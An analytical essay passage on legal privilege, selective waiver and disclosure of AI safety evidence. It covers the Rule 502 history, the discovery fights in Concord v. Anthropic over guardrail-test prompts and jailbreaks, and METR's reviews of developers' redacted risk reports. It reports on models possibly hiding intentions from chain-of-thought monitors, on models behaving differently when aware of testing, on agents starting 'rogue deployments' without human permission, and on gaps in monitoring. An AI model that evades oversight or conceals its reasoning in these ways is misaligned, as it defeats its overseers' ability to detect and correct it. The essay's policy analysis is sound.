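A government AI tester could count as either an ally or an adversary. A tester with no enforcement powers looks more like an ally. A developer should be more careful about sharing protected material with a tester that can fine it, or that can pass documents to an agency with that power.

### The provision dropped from Rule 502

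Courts kept saying that Congress should decide whether to allow selective waiver. Congress had already declined to do so in 1984, when it rejected an SEC proposal to write selective waiver into the securities laws, according to New York Legal Ethics Reporter.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included a selective-waiver provision in its 2006 draft of Rule 502, in brackets to invite comment. Under this provision, a company that gave protected material to a federal agency exercising regulatory, investigative or enforcement powers would have kept its protection against private parties in both state and federal courts. The committee decided not to require a confidentiality agreement, because lawyers would argue over whether each one was strict enough.

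The draft rule drew 73 comments and more than 30 witnesses at two public hearings, according to the judiciary's *Legislative Report Jun 2007* (2007). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules called selective waiver "without question the most controversial part" of the proposal in its *Minutes of the Meeting of April 12-13, 2007* (2007). Government agencies strongly supported selective waiver, while bar groups and private lawyers, including many who represented companies, opposed it.

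Company lawyers opposed selective waiver, even though it would have given their clients extra protection. The risk of private lawsuits gave companies a respectable reason to refuse when agencies asked for privileged files, and selective waiver would have removed it. The lawyers complained of a "culture of waiver", in which agencies pressed companies to hand over these files in return for leniency. In one survey of company lawyers, nearly 75% said that agencies expected a company under investigation to give up its privileges. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2007), which represents in-house lawyers, told the rulemakers that its own surveys showed the erosion of privilege to be routine. Plaintiffs' lawyers objected to selective waiver because their clients needed the evidence to recover their losses.

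The committee had asked for evidence that the provision would increase cooperation or cut the cost of investigations. Cyril Smith, a lawyer who represented targets and witnesses in white-collar cases, replied that the risk of wider waiver had never determined whether a client disclosed information. He gave the example of M&T, a mortgage lender that faced claims that employees had forged signatures on federally insured loans. M&T gave the housing department a detailed report to protect its right to approve such loans without prior government review. A judge later allowed the private plaintiff to obtain the report, but not the underlying investigative files, and M&T avoided regulatory penalties.

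Plenty of companies will disclose without protection, but we can't tell from this history how much more they would disclose with it. Cases about selective waiver come from companies that disclosed something, so companies that disclosed nothing don't appear in them. Qwest cooperated and still withheld many of its privileged pages. Emery therefore goes too far in reading this history as proof that companies need no further encouragement.

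The committee concluded that it could not answer the factual question and should not answer the political one. Members also noted that a workable provision would have to bind state courts, most of which rejected selective waiver. In April 2007 they voted unanimously to drop the selective-waiver provision. They sent Congress a separate report with the arguments on both sides and draft wording for a statute, but took no position. Congress enacted Rule 502 the next year without the provision.

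### Court orders and the exception for banks

Rule 502(d) lets a federal judge order that a disclosure "connected with the litigation pending before the court" does not waive privilege or protection. The order binds every other federal and state court, including in cases between other parties. An early committee draft required the parties to agree to the order, but the enacted rule does not.

The main purpose of a Rule 502(d) order is to make document exchange cheaper. Under a typical order, a party can hand over a large file with little or no privilege review and take back any protected documents that turn up. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* quotes Representative Sheila Jackson-Lee, the rule's sponsor, as saying that the rule gives courts no basis for enabling parties "to agree to a selective waiver". The second part of the series distinguishes selective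 waiver from taking a document back, because a party that takes a document back has tried to keep it confidential, while one that lets its opponent keep and use it has not. Even so, the firm reports that a growing number of courts cite Rule 502(d) to permit selective waiver.

Rule 502(d) orders are little help to AI developers in routine testing, because a developer that sends a file to an evaluator before releasing a model usually has no pending lawsuit and therefore no judge to ask for one. If the customer in the hypothetical lawsuit over the chatbot's weapons safeguard needed to inspect a large file, an order could protect the developer against later plaintiffs, but it could not protect what the developer had given an evaluator months earlier.

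Banks have the protection that other companies were refused. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress added in 2006, anyone who submits information to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision can still assert any privilege in it against everyone else. The provision covers federal, state and foreign supervisors and does not require a confidentiality agreement.

Bank examiners can demand to see almost anything, so a bank has much less opportunity to trade selected documents for leniency. The Association of Corporate Counsel opposed a general selective-waiver rule but thought industries whose regulators already had such access might be good candidates for their own exceptions.

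### What an AI developer risks by sharing

To find out whether a safeguard works, an evaluator needs test logs, transcripts, details of the methods and probably access to the model. Most of this was never privileged, so the developer has no privilege to lose by sharing it. The logs might contain trade secrets, but an owner can share a trade secret with someone who has promised to keep it confidential and still be taking reasonable measures to protect it. Companies routinely do this with suppliers and contractors. If the evaluator is a federal agency, the public can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act has an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The SEC's lawyers acknowledged some risk that the exemption would not cover everything.

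The risk is much greater for legal analysis. Documents 8 to 10 are the lawyers' advice on whether the chatbot's developer could advertise the safeguard. If the developer gave them to an evaluator, it would probably lose the privilege for them, even with a confidentiality agreement, because the evaluator would be assessing the safeguard rather than helping the lawyers advise their client. A disclosure to a private evaluator would also be harder to protect than the disclosure to the SEC in *Diversified*, since even the Eighth Circuit's exception was for a disclosure to the government.

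Documents 1 to 4, the engineers' accounts for the chief lawyer, are privileged too, but the developer can give the evaluator the original test records instead. A company that cites waiver as a reason to withhold test results from an evaluator should therefore have to explain why the results are privileged.

Anthropic makes a fairly narrow claim of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows it to redact a risk report sent to an outside reviewer only when needed to comply with legal prohibitions or to maintain the company's legal rights. A footnote to section 3.6.2 gives the example of information whose disclosure "would endanger our legal right to treat it as confidential". Anthropic calls this situation uncommon and says that sensitivity or the risk of a leak would not be enough to justify a redaction.

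Anthropic does not say which right it has in mind. Attorney-client privilege is the obvious candidate, since showing legal advice to the reviewer could waive it. Trade secrecy fits less well, because the policy also bars reviewers from disclosing confidential information. If the footnote refers to privilege, it is reasonable and should affect few of the facts a reviewer needs. But the reviewer cannot check this from the redacted copy, and a company could stretch the exception by asking its lawyers to commission more of its safety analysis.

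### A bank-style statute for evaluators

Congress could provide that a developer does not waive privilege by submitting material to an approved AI evaluator. If the statute also bound state courts, the developer could no longer cite the risk of waiver as a reason to redact legal advice. It could still have other reasons to redact material, such as national security restrictions and promises to business partners.

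Copying the bank provision word for word would be a mistake, because most AI evaluators have neither the powers nor the independence of a bank supervisor. Anthropic, for example, chooses its own reviewers, although its policy sets standards for their independence and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve them. A developer that controlled what the evaluator saw could submit its most reassuring legal memoranda, withhold the rest and keep the privilege for all of them. The protection would be easier to justify if the evaluator could demand the whole file.

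Publication also complicates selective waiver. The SEC wanted companies to keep their privilege even after it had used their documents in open court, and critics of the 2006 draft asked what would be left to protect by then. AI evaluators are often supposed to publish their conclusions. If a report quoted the developer's legal advice, a statute would have to specify whether a plaintiff could use the quotation.

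How much a statute would hurt plaintiffs depends on what the developer would have shared without one. Suppose the developer would have given an evaluator only document 8, which the customer could then probably obtain too. With a statute, the developer might share documents 8 to 10, so the evaluator would gain two documents and the customer would lose one. If the developer would otherwise have redacted all three, as Anthropic's footnote seems to allow, the customer would lose nothing. In either case, the customer could still demand the test logs and question the engineers.

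Plaintiffs would lose more if developers began sending ordinary safety analysis through their lawyers, knowing that they could still show it to an evaluator. A developer might also advertise that an independent evaluator had read its confidential files and found nothing wrong, while customers could not read them. The bank provision would not stop a court from finding at-issue waiver if the developer used that endorsement as a defence at trial. Advertising alone would probably not lead to that finding, given the decision about Alan Dershowitz's book on the von Bulow case.

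State governments could lose evidence as well. *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty* argues that a federal selective-waiver law would undercut state attorneys general, who enforce state law against companies. The provision dropped from Rule 502 would have preserved privileges only against private parties, but the bank statute preserves them against everyone except the supervisor. If the bank statute were copied directly for AI evaluators, a developer could show them privileged papers and still withhold those papers from a state attorney general investigating its safety claims.

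## How have courts applied these rules to tests of AI models?

Judges have applied waiver law to tests of AI models in a few copyright suits. In these suits, the copyright owner prompts a chatbot, shows the court the replies that look like copying, and withholds the rest, which the developer then requests. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a magistrate judge in California refused such a request in May 2025 but granted much of it in December, because by then the song owners planned to call their testers as witnesses. Magistrate judges also found waivers in two disputes involving OpenAI, but district judges set both findings aside.

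Magistrate judges handle many disputes over evidence before trial. The district judge in charge of the case can overrule them.

### Why Anthropic wanted the failed prompts

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They allege that Anthropic copied song lyrics to train Claude and that Claude repeated lyrics to people who asked. The case covers 499 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3b lyrics suit*. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain its guardrails, which are safeguards intended to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics.

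The publishers investigated Claude before suing and used some of the results in their complaint and their request for an injunction. They considered a prompt successful if Claude produced lyrics, and failed if the guardrails stopped Claude or it replied with something else. Anthropic could therefore use the failures to argue that its guardrails usually worked.

Who typed the prompts also mattered. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the court at first dismissed claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. If most of the lyrics in evidence had come from the publishers' own investigators, Anthropic could argue that ordinary users rarely saw any.

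### From a refusal to three counts

Anthropic asked for all the prompts the publishers had entered, the replies they received and the settings they used. It argued that lyrics were not easy to obtain if each success had taken hundreds of failed attempts.

In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), issued on May 23 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused Anthropic's demand for the rest of the publishers' tests. She held that the failed prompts and their settings were work product. The publishers had waived part of that protection by relying on some of their tests, but they had already produced everything they relied on, about 4,659 records, each pairing a prompt with Claude's reply. She found the demand for everything else too broad under the *Sanmina* rule, which requires a waiver to be closely tailored to the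 opponent's needs. The publishers had cited their prompts only as examples, and nobody yet knew what evidence they would use to prove that Claude gave out lyrics easily or on a massive scale. She left Anthropic free to make narrower requests.

The landfill plaintiffs in *Fresh Air* fared worse two months later, but Waste Management could not repeat their air samples, whereas Anthropic could still test Claude and kept logs of what users had typed.

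The publishers wanted those logs to find out how often Claude's users asked for lyrics. In March, van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample and barred it from arguing later that the sample was unrepresentative. In May she set the size at five million records, drawn at random from about six months in 2023 and 2024, with half from before the lawsuit and half from after it. The sample had to be this large because both sides expected only about six records in 100,000 to be relevant, or roughly 300 in the whole sample.

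By October the publishers' plans were clearer. To show that the guardrails did not work, they would use statistics from Anthropic's records and the fact that their own investigators had obtained lyrics on certain dates. Van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver." If the publishers were going to show that the guardrails had sometimes failed, Anthropic was entitled to discover "the number of times its guardrails did not fail", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II* (2025), a post on a blog about AI litigation, quotes her. She ordered the publishers to disclose three counts from the five-million-record sample:

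1. how many of the records came from the publishers or their agents;
2. how many of those prompts had produced song lyrics;
3. how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics.

She also ordered similar overall figures for the publishers' investigation, but not the text of the failed prompts.

Anthropic had asked instead for the investigators' usernames and e-mail addresses, so that it could identify their prompts in its logs. It already had copies of at least some of the publishers' secret tests but could not tell which ones they were. Van Keulen refused. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), she feared that the names would be "the key it needs to unlock the door" to the prompts.

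The two sides were soon arguing about another set of records, about 15,000 that Anthropic had given the publishers after searching its logs for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. Anthropic wanted the same three counts for this set. The publishers objected that the records were not a random sample, so the counts would be misleading, and that a smaller set would make it easier to work out which prompts were theirs. They said they would use the set only for evidence about other users. Anthropic answered that the publishers could explain the context to the court, and that a risk of misleading people was no reason to withhold the counts. The same answer could apply to AI developers who worry that the public will misread their raw test results.

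Magistrate Judge van Keulen sided with Anthropic in November but did not let it depose witnesses about the numbers (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*).

### The numerator and the denominator

Anthropic still wanted the prompts themselves. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music’s investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025) gives several reasons they might matter. An investigator could have made up results or used elaborate tricks no ordinary user would try. Effective guardrails would also be evidence that any infringement was not deliberate. The publishers replied that van Keulen had already ruled that the prompts were work product.

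This time she asked for the complete deposition transcripts of three witnesses and held a hearing. In her December 18 ruling, she treated the publishers' tests differently depending on when they took place and what the publishers wanted to prove with them.

The publishers planned to have their investigator and witnesses from their own companies testify that they had obtained lyrics despite the guardrails, using prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* explains that Judge van Keulen thought this testimony meant Anthropic had to be able to ask how the successful prompts differed from the unsuccessful ones, whether the investigators had used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and whether ordinary users would actually type such prompts, even if they could. She ordered the publishers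 to produce every prompt these witnesses had used after the suit began, with every reply, whether or not it contained lyrics.

The order included prompts that lawyers had written and given to an investigator or a company witness, but prompts the lawyers had kept to themselves stayed protected. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) advises companies to decide before testing whether they will ever use the results as evidence, and to keep a complete record if they might.

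That line lets a party withhold unfavorable results. Suppose a lawyer privately tries 1,000 prompts, finds ten that produce lyrics and gives only those ten to an investigator. The investigator could truthfully testify to ten successes in ten attempts. Anthropic could ask where the prompts came from, but it could not read the 990 that failed. It would learn how many there were only if the publishers had to include their lawyers' attempts in their count. An AI developer could do much the same by running informal trials first and treating only the last one as the official test.

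The publishers said they would use the tests run before the lawsuit mainly to show that lyrics were easy to obtain and that Anthropic infringed deliberately, rather than to challenge the guardrails. Van Keulen decided that the wording of the failed prompts mattered much less for those purposes, and that Anthropic could cross-examine the witnesses using statistics. Anthropic got the numbers of successful and failed prompts, but not the text of the failed ones.

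This part of the ruling is harder to defend. Whether lyrics are easy to obtain depends on how contorted a prompt has to be and how many attempts it takes. But Anthropic could already read the successful prompts that the publishers relied on, so it had some evidence to argue from.

**The five-million-record sample.** Van Keulen said the publishers had read her October order too narrowly. If they were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The numerator is the number of successes and the denominator is the number of attempts. An investigator who obtained lyrics 40 times might have made 50 attempts, in which case the guardrails would have failed 80% of the time, or 4,000, in which case they would have failed 1% of the time. Testimony that mentioned only the 40 successes would not show which failure rate was correct.

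Counting the attempts was complicated, and the two sides disagreed about replies in which Claude had apparently made up the lyrics. For the sample and for both sets of tests, the publishers had to give separate figures for replies with lyrics, disputed replies, replies in which the guardrails had worked, and other harmless replies. Van Keulen admitted that the categories were partly subjective. Someone testing a weapons safeguard would face a similar problem with a reply that was dangerous in outline but wrong in the details.

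Over seven months, van Keulen gave Anthropic more information about the publishers' tests as the publishers said more about how they would use them. In May, the publishers had only given examples in court papers, and Anthropic got nothing further. In October, she gave Anthropic access to the counts because the publishers planned to use their investigators' successes as evidence. The prospect of live testimony led her to grant access to the prompts as well. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* quotes her explanation that "the need for effective cross-examination defines how far the waiver extends".

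### Whether the ruling will last

Anthropic had asked the district judge, Eumi Lee, to reverse the parts of the October order that went against it. In April 2026, a motion for relief from van Keulen's orders was still pending. Lee put the motion on hold while the parties negotiated, noting that they had come close to an agreement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) does not rule on waiver or identify which of van Keulen's orders the motion challenges. If the December ruling is among them, Lee could still overturn it.

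The same month, Anthropic asked Lee to decide the case in its favour without a trial. It argued in part that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs they complained about, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Lee was still hearing arguments in late October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

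### Why the authors kept their failed tests

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors who sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their books kept their failed tests private. They attached to their complaint an exhibit of prompts asking for summaries, along with ChatGPT's replies. According to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), OpenAI responded by requesting all the authors' prompts and outputs, including the unhelpful ones.

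A magistrate judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that the account settings and failed tests were factual work product and that the authors had waived protection for them. In August 2024 the district judge held that this misapplied the law. The prompts were opinion work product because the authors' lawyers had written them and they revealed the lawyers' thinking about "how to interrogate ChatGPT". Courts in the Ninth Circuit almost never order a party to hand over opinion work product.

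In May 2025, Van Keulen followed *Tremblay* and ruled that the publishers' failed prompts were work product. Inside Class Actions' *A closer look the discoverability of artificial intelligence prompts* (2026) cites the two decisions together as a sign that courts will protect prompts used in legal strategy. Van Keulen's later orders show how limited that protection can be. A list of failed prompts might reveal what the lawyers were trying to prove, but a count reveals very little. The opponent also has a much stronger need to see the tests when a witness will describe them to a jury than when they are an exhibit to a complaint.

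The protection also depends on a lawyer's involvement. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that an executive accused of fraud could not withhold documents he had created on his own using Claude and later sent to his lawyers. An AI developer's engineers usually write their own test prompts as part of their ordinary work, so *Tremblay* would rarely protect those prompts.

### OpenAI's deleted datasets

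The other OpenAI dispute was about the company's statements rather than its tests. Before authors and publishers sued, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, two datasets made from pirated books. It said it had deleted them for "non-use".

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI had waived privilege over its communications with lawyers about deleting datasets of books from a pirate library. Sterne Kessler gives two grounds for the ruling besides the disclosure of "non-use". OpenAI had made its privilege claims a "moving target" by changing them, and it had put its state of mind at issue by denying that it had infringed copyright deliberately. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce its 2022 communications about why it deleted the datasets, along with all its internal references to the library. She also allowed the plaintiffs to question its in-house lawyers under oath.

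District Judge Sidney Stein set the whole order aside on February 6, 2026. He held that "non-use" revealed nothing privileged, and he rejected the "moving target" finding. OpenAI had described its position clumsily and had wrongly told a witness not to answer questions about unprivileged facts, but it had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers, and its mistakes did not justify a waiver.

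Stein's third holding matters most for other defendants. The plaintiffs had to prove that any infringement was deliberate, and OpenAI could deny it without relying on legal advice. The result would have been different if OpenAI had claimed to believe in good faith that it was acting lawfully, as Musk and his co-defendants had planned to do. OpenAI promised not to offer evidence about its state of mind at trial, so it can't tell the jury that it meant well. This could prove expensive, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant deliberately infringed.

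OpenAI kept its privilege after stating a fact about its use of a dataset, because the plaintiffs could ask its engineers about that use without seeing its lawyers' communications. The publishers lost some of their protection after stating that Claude had given their investigators lyrics. Those successes came from the protected investigation, and the publishers wanted a jury to draw conclusions from them. Anthropic could not test those conclusions without learning more about the investigation.

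### When the developer runs the tests

Suppose the customer's invented lawsuit over the chatbot's weapons safeguard reaches trial. If the developer simply denies that the safeguard is defective, it could probably still withhold its privileged file under Stein's reasoning. If one of its engineers testifies that the safeguard refused every request, van Keulen's reasoning would let the customer see that engineer's other attempts to get past it, including any that succeeded, even if a lawyer had suggested some of the prompts.

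The customer could probably get most of the test results without arguing about waiver, since routine tests are not work product. In *Concord*, Anthropic had to produce millions of records from its own logs. It had marked some earlier records, usage statistics and two training datasets for the opposing lawyers' eyes only. Van Keulen kept that restriction for the datasets and the most detailed usage figures but relaxed it for the rest. The restriction limited who could read the material but did not let Anthropic withhold it.

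Anthropic later offered to produce a list of other songs in one of its datasets if the publishers first promised not to use the list outside the case. *Order re Discovery Disputes* (van Keulen, 2025) rejected the condition because a court order already limited how the publishers could use confidential material.

In these cases, the publishers and authors were trying to prove their own cases with tests of someone else's model, and OpenAI was protecting its conversations with lawyers. None of the rulings concerned safety evidence that a developer had published. Van Keulen's reasoning depended on a witness, a cross-examination and a judge who could order one side to produce its files. The reader of a system card has none of these, and the decision about Dershowitz's book would not help that reader.

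The numerator-and-denominator principle is easier to apply to AI confidentiality claims than waiver is. A system card may give both the number of requests the testers made and the number the model refused. That can make a single test look complete, but the reader still does not know how many other tests the developer ran on the same safeguard. In the invented case, publishing the number of tests and their results would correct the impression left by document 1 without describing any of the tricks in documents 2 to 4.

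## What have AI developers published about safety, and what have they withheld?

Readers of a developer's safety report usually cannot compare it with the material the developer left out. A few outsiders can, and much of what they have written comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2025 and 2026, METR saw private evidence from four companies. In the cases below, that evidence never overturned a company's conclusion that the risk was low. But when METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it found the private evidence less reassuring than the public version about both the company's monitoring and how much AI was speeding up its research.

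A developer can withhold evidence by redacting its own report, and later by redacting what a reviewer writes about the evidence.

### Small redactions in 2025

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and published its findings with some material removed. METR's Lucas Sato wrote in a reply on the forum LessWrong that the omissions were details of a checklist of assumptions METR had asked OpenAI about, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background to an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. He said none of them had affected the conclusions. The redactions look harmless, but outsiders have to rely on METR's account of them.

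In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR, which had read redacted and unredacted drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions in Anthropic's report as relatively small. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was progressing. It marked each redaction where it occurred and said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the removed material fit those reasons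 and found the redactions justified on balance.

One group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. Anthropic had written the report mainly about Claude Opus 4, but it wanted the conclusion to cover Opus 4.1 too. It also argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Its evidence included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance if training methods had not improved. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this evidence for the public. In the final version, Anthropic said it had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of how the two Opus models differed. METR thought it appropriate to redact the estimate and the details themselves. It relied on redacted information when it agreed that the conclusion covered Opus 4.1, though it could not directly verify the compute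 estimates.

This is the clearest case of a justified redaction. Readers could see where material was missing and roughly what it was, and a reviewer who had read the material told them how much it mattered.

The same review exposed a mistake unrelated to redaction. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist like OpenAI's, and one question was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing them down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

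Anthropic does not seem to have made a misleading selection here. It had given a wrong answer in a private document, and a reviewer who read only the redacted passages would have missed it. METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### When the published evidence is weak

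In two reviews in the spring of 2026, METR's complaints were mostly about the quality of Anthropic's evidence and reasoning.

The first review, published in March, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a version containing five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

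The second review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI taking over research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the report to rely on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests.

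Neither case shows a misleading selection, although counting a blank as a "no" made the survey look slightly better than it was. Publishing every withheld page would not have made the sample larger. In both cases, METR was also reassured by what had or had not happened since the model's release. There is no such public record for a model that a company uses only internally.

### Four companies at once

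The best evidence on Google and Meta comes from a pilot exercise that also included Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

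METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, opens by stating that none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

That statement is reassuring about the conclusions but gives readers much less information about each company. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. It did not tell readers that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also withheld some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

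Any participant could also leave without the public finding out, up until it approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn, the published report might have looked the same. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

The exercise suggests that in early 2026 the companies could protect a good deal of confidential material without hiding the basis for METR's main conclusions. It does not show that any particular company's selection was misleading or that its redactions were justified.

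### Monitoring in the August 2026 report

Anthropic chose to publish plenty of unfavourable evidence in its August 2026 risk report. It disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted 11 months and that the company downgraded its own verdict from February. Mowshowitz's list of topics in *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a production training run in which Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

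Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

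Anthropic's public report has a long appendix on monitoring inside the company, including a part on its important limitations. But if METR is right, someone who read all of it would still have come away too confident, so the choice of what to publish was misleading, whatever Anthropic's motive.

Anthropic may still have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But that reason doesn't justify leaving out the fact that the withheld examples were less favourable than the published ones. Anthropic could have disclosed this without describing any of the examples, as METR did.

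The company let METR publish the finding, though it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The withheld examples did not change the overall conclusion because it depended mostly on what the models could not do. As models become more capable, the case for low risk will have to depend more on safeguards such as monitoring, and a similar omission could then change the conclusion.

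### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second difference was that Anthropic was less certain in the private version than in the public one that the speed-up from AI was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in the public report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it considered more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

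METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic can fairly say that its public statement matched its best estimate. But someone reading "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2. If Brinsa's account is accurate, the statement is a half-truth, and a clearer case of misleading selection than the monitoring examples, because the missing qualification, "it seems plausible", would have been easy to publish and probably wouldn't have helped a competitor.

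The difference affected how a reader would judge Anthropic's own safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's evaluators had seen the private report and a large amount of other non-public data.

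### Evidence that METR could not publish

On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

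In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

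The public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. It consists mainly of Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The evaluators based their judgment of "about twice" partly on evidence that readers can't see.

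Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that the redacted material contains a stronger case. That may be so, but METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. Publishing everything might have made the company's internal argument public without settling it.

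Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

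The reason is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which a rival could use to decide where to put its own researchers. The redactions also didn't make Anthropic look better. The company let METR publish a conclusion less comfortable than its own statement in August, and removed evidence that supported it. The selection does not look misleading, but outsiders can't tell whether each redaction was justified. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the study at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

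Anthropic also dropped one part of the study midway, METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so we can't infer anything about the division itself. But the episode shows that a developer can keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, by stopping a reviewer from collecting it.

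A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal capacity that a reviewer's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Public evidence also lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. That kind of check would have helped readers of the Anthropic study. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

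Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some details to protect their intellectual property. She points to METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR described its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the result is still "about as good as mine", which could not be said of the Anthropic study.

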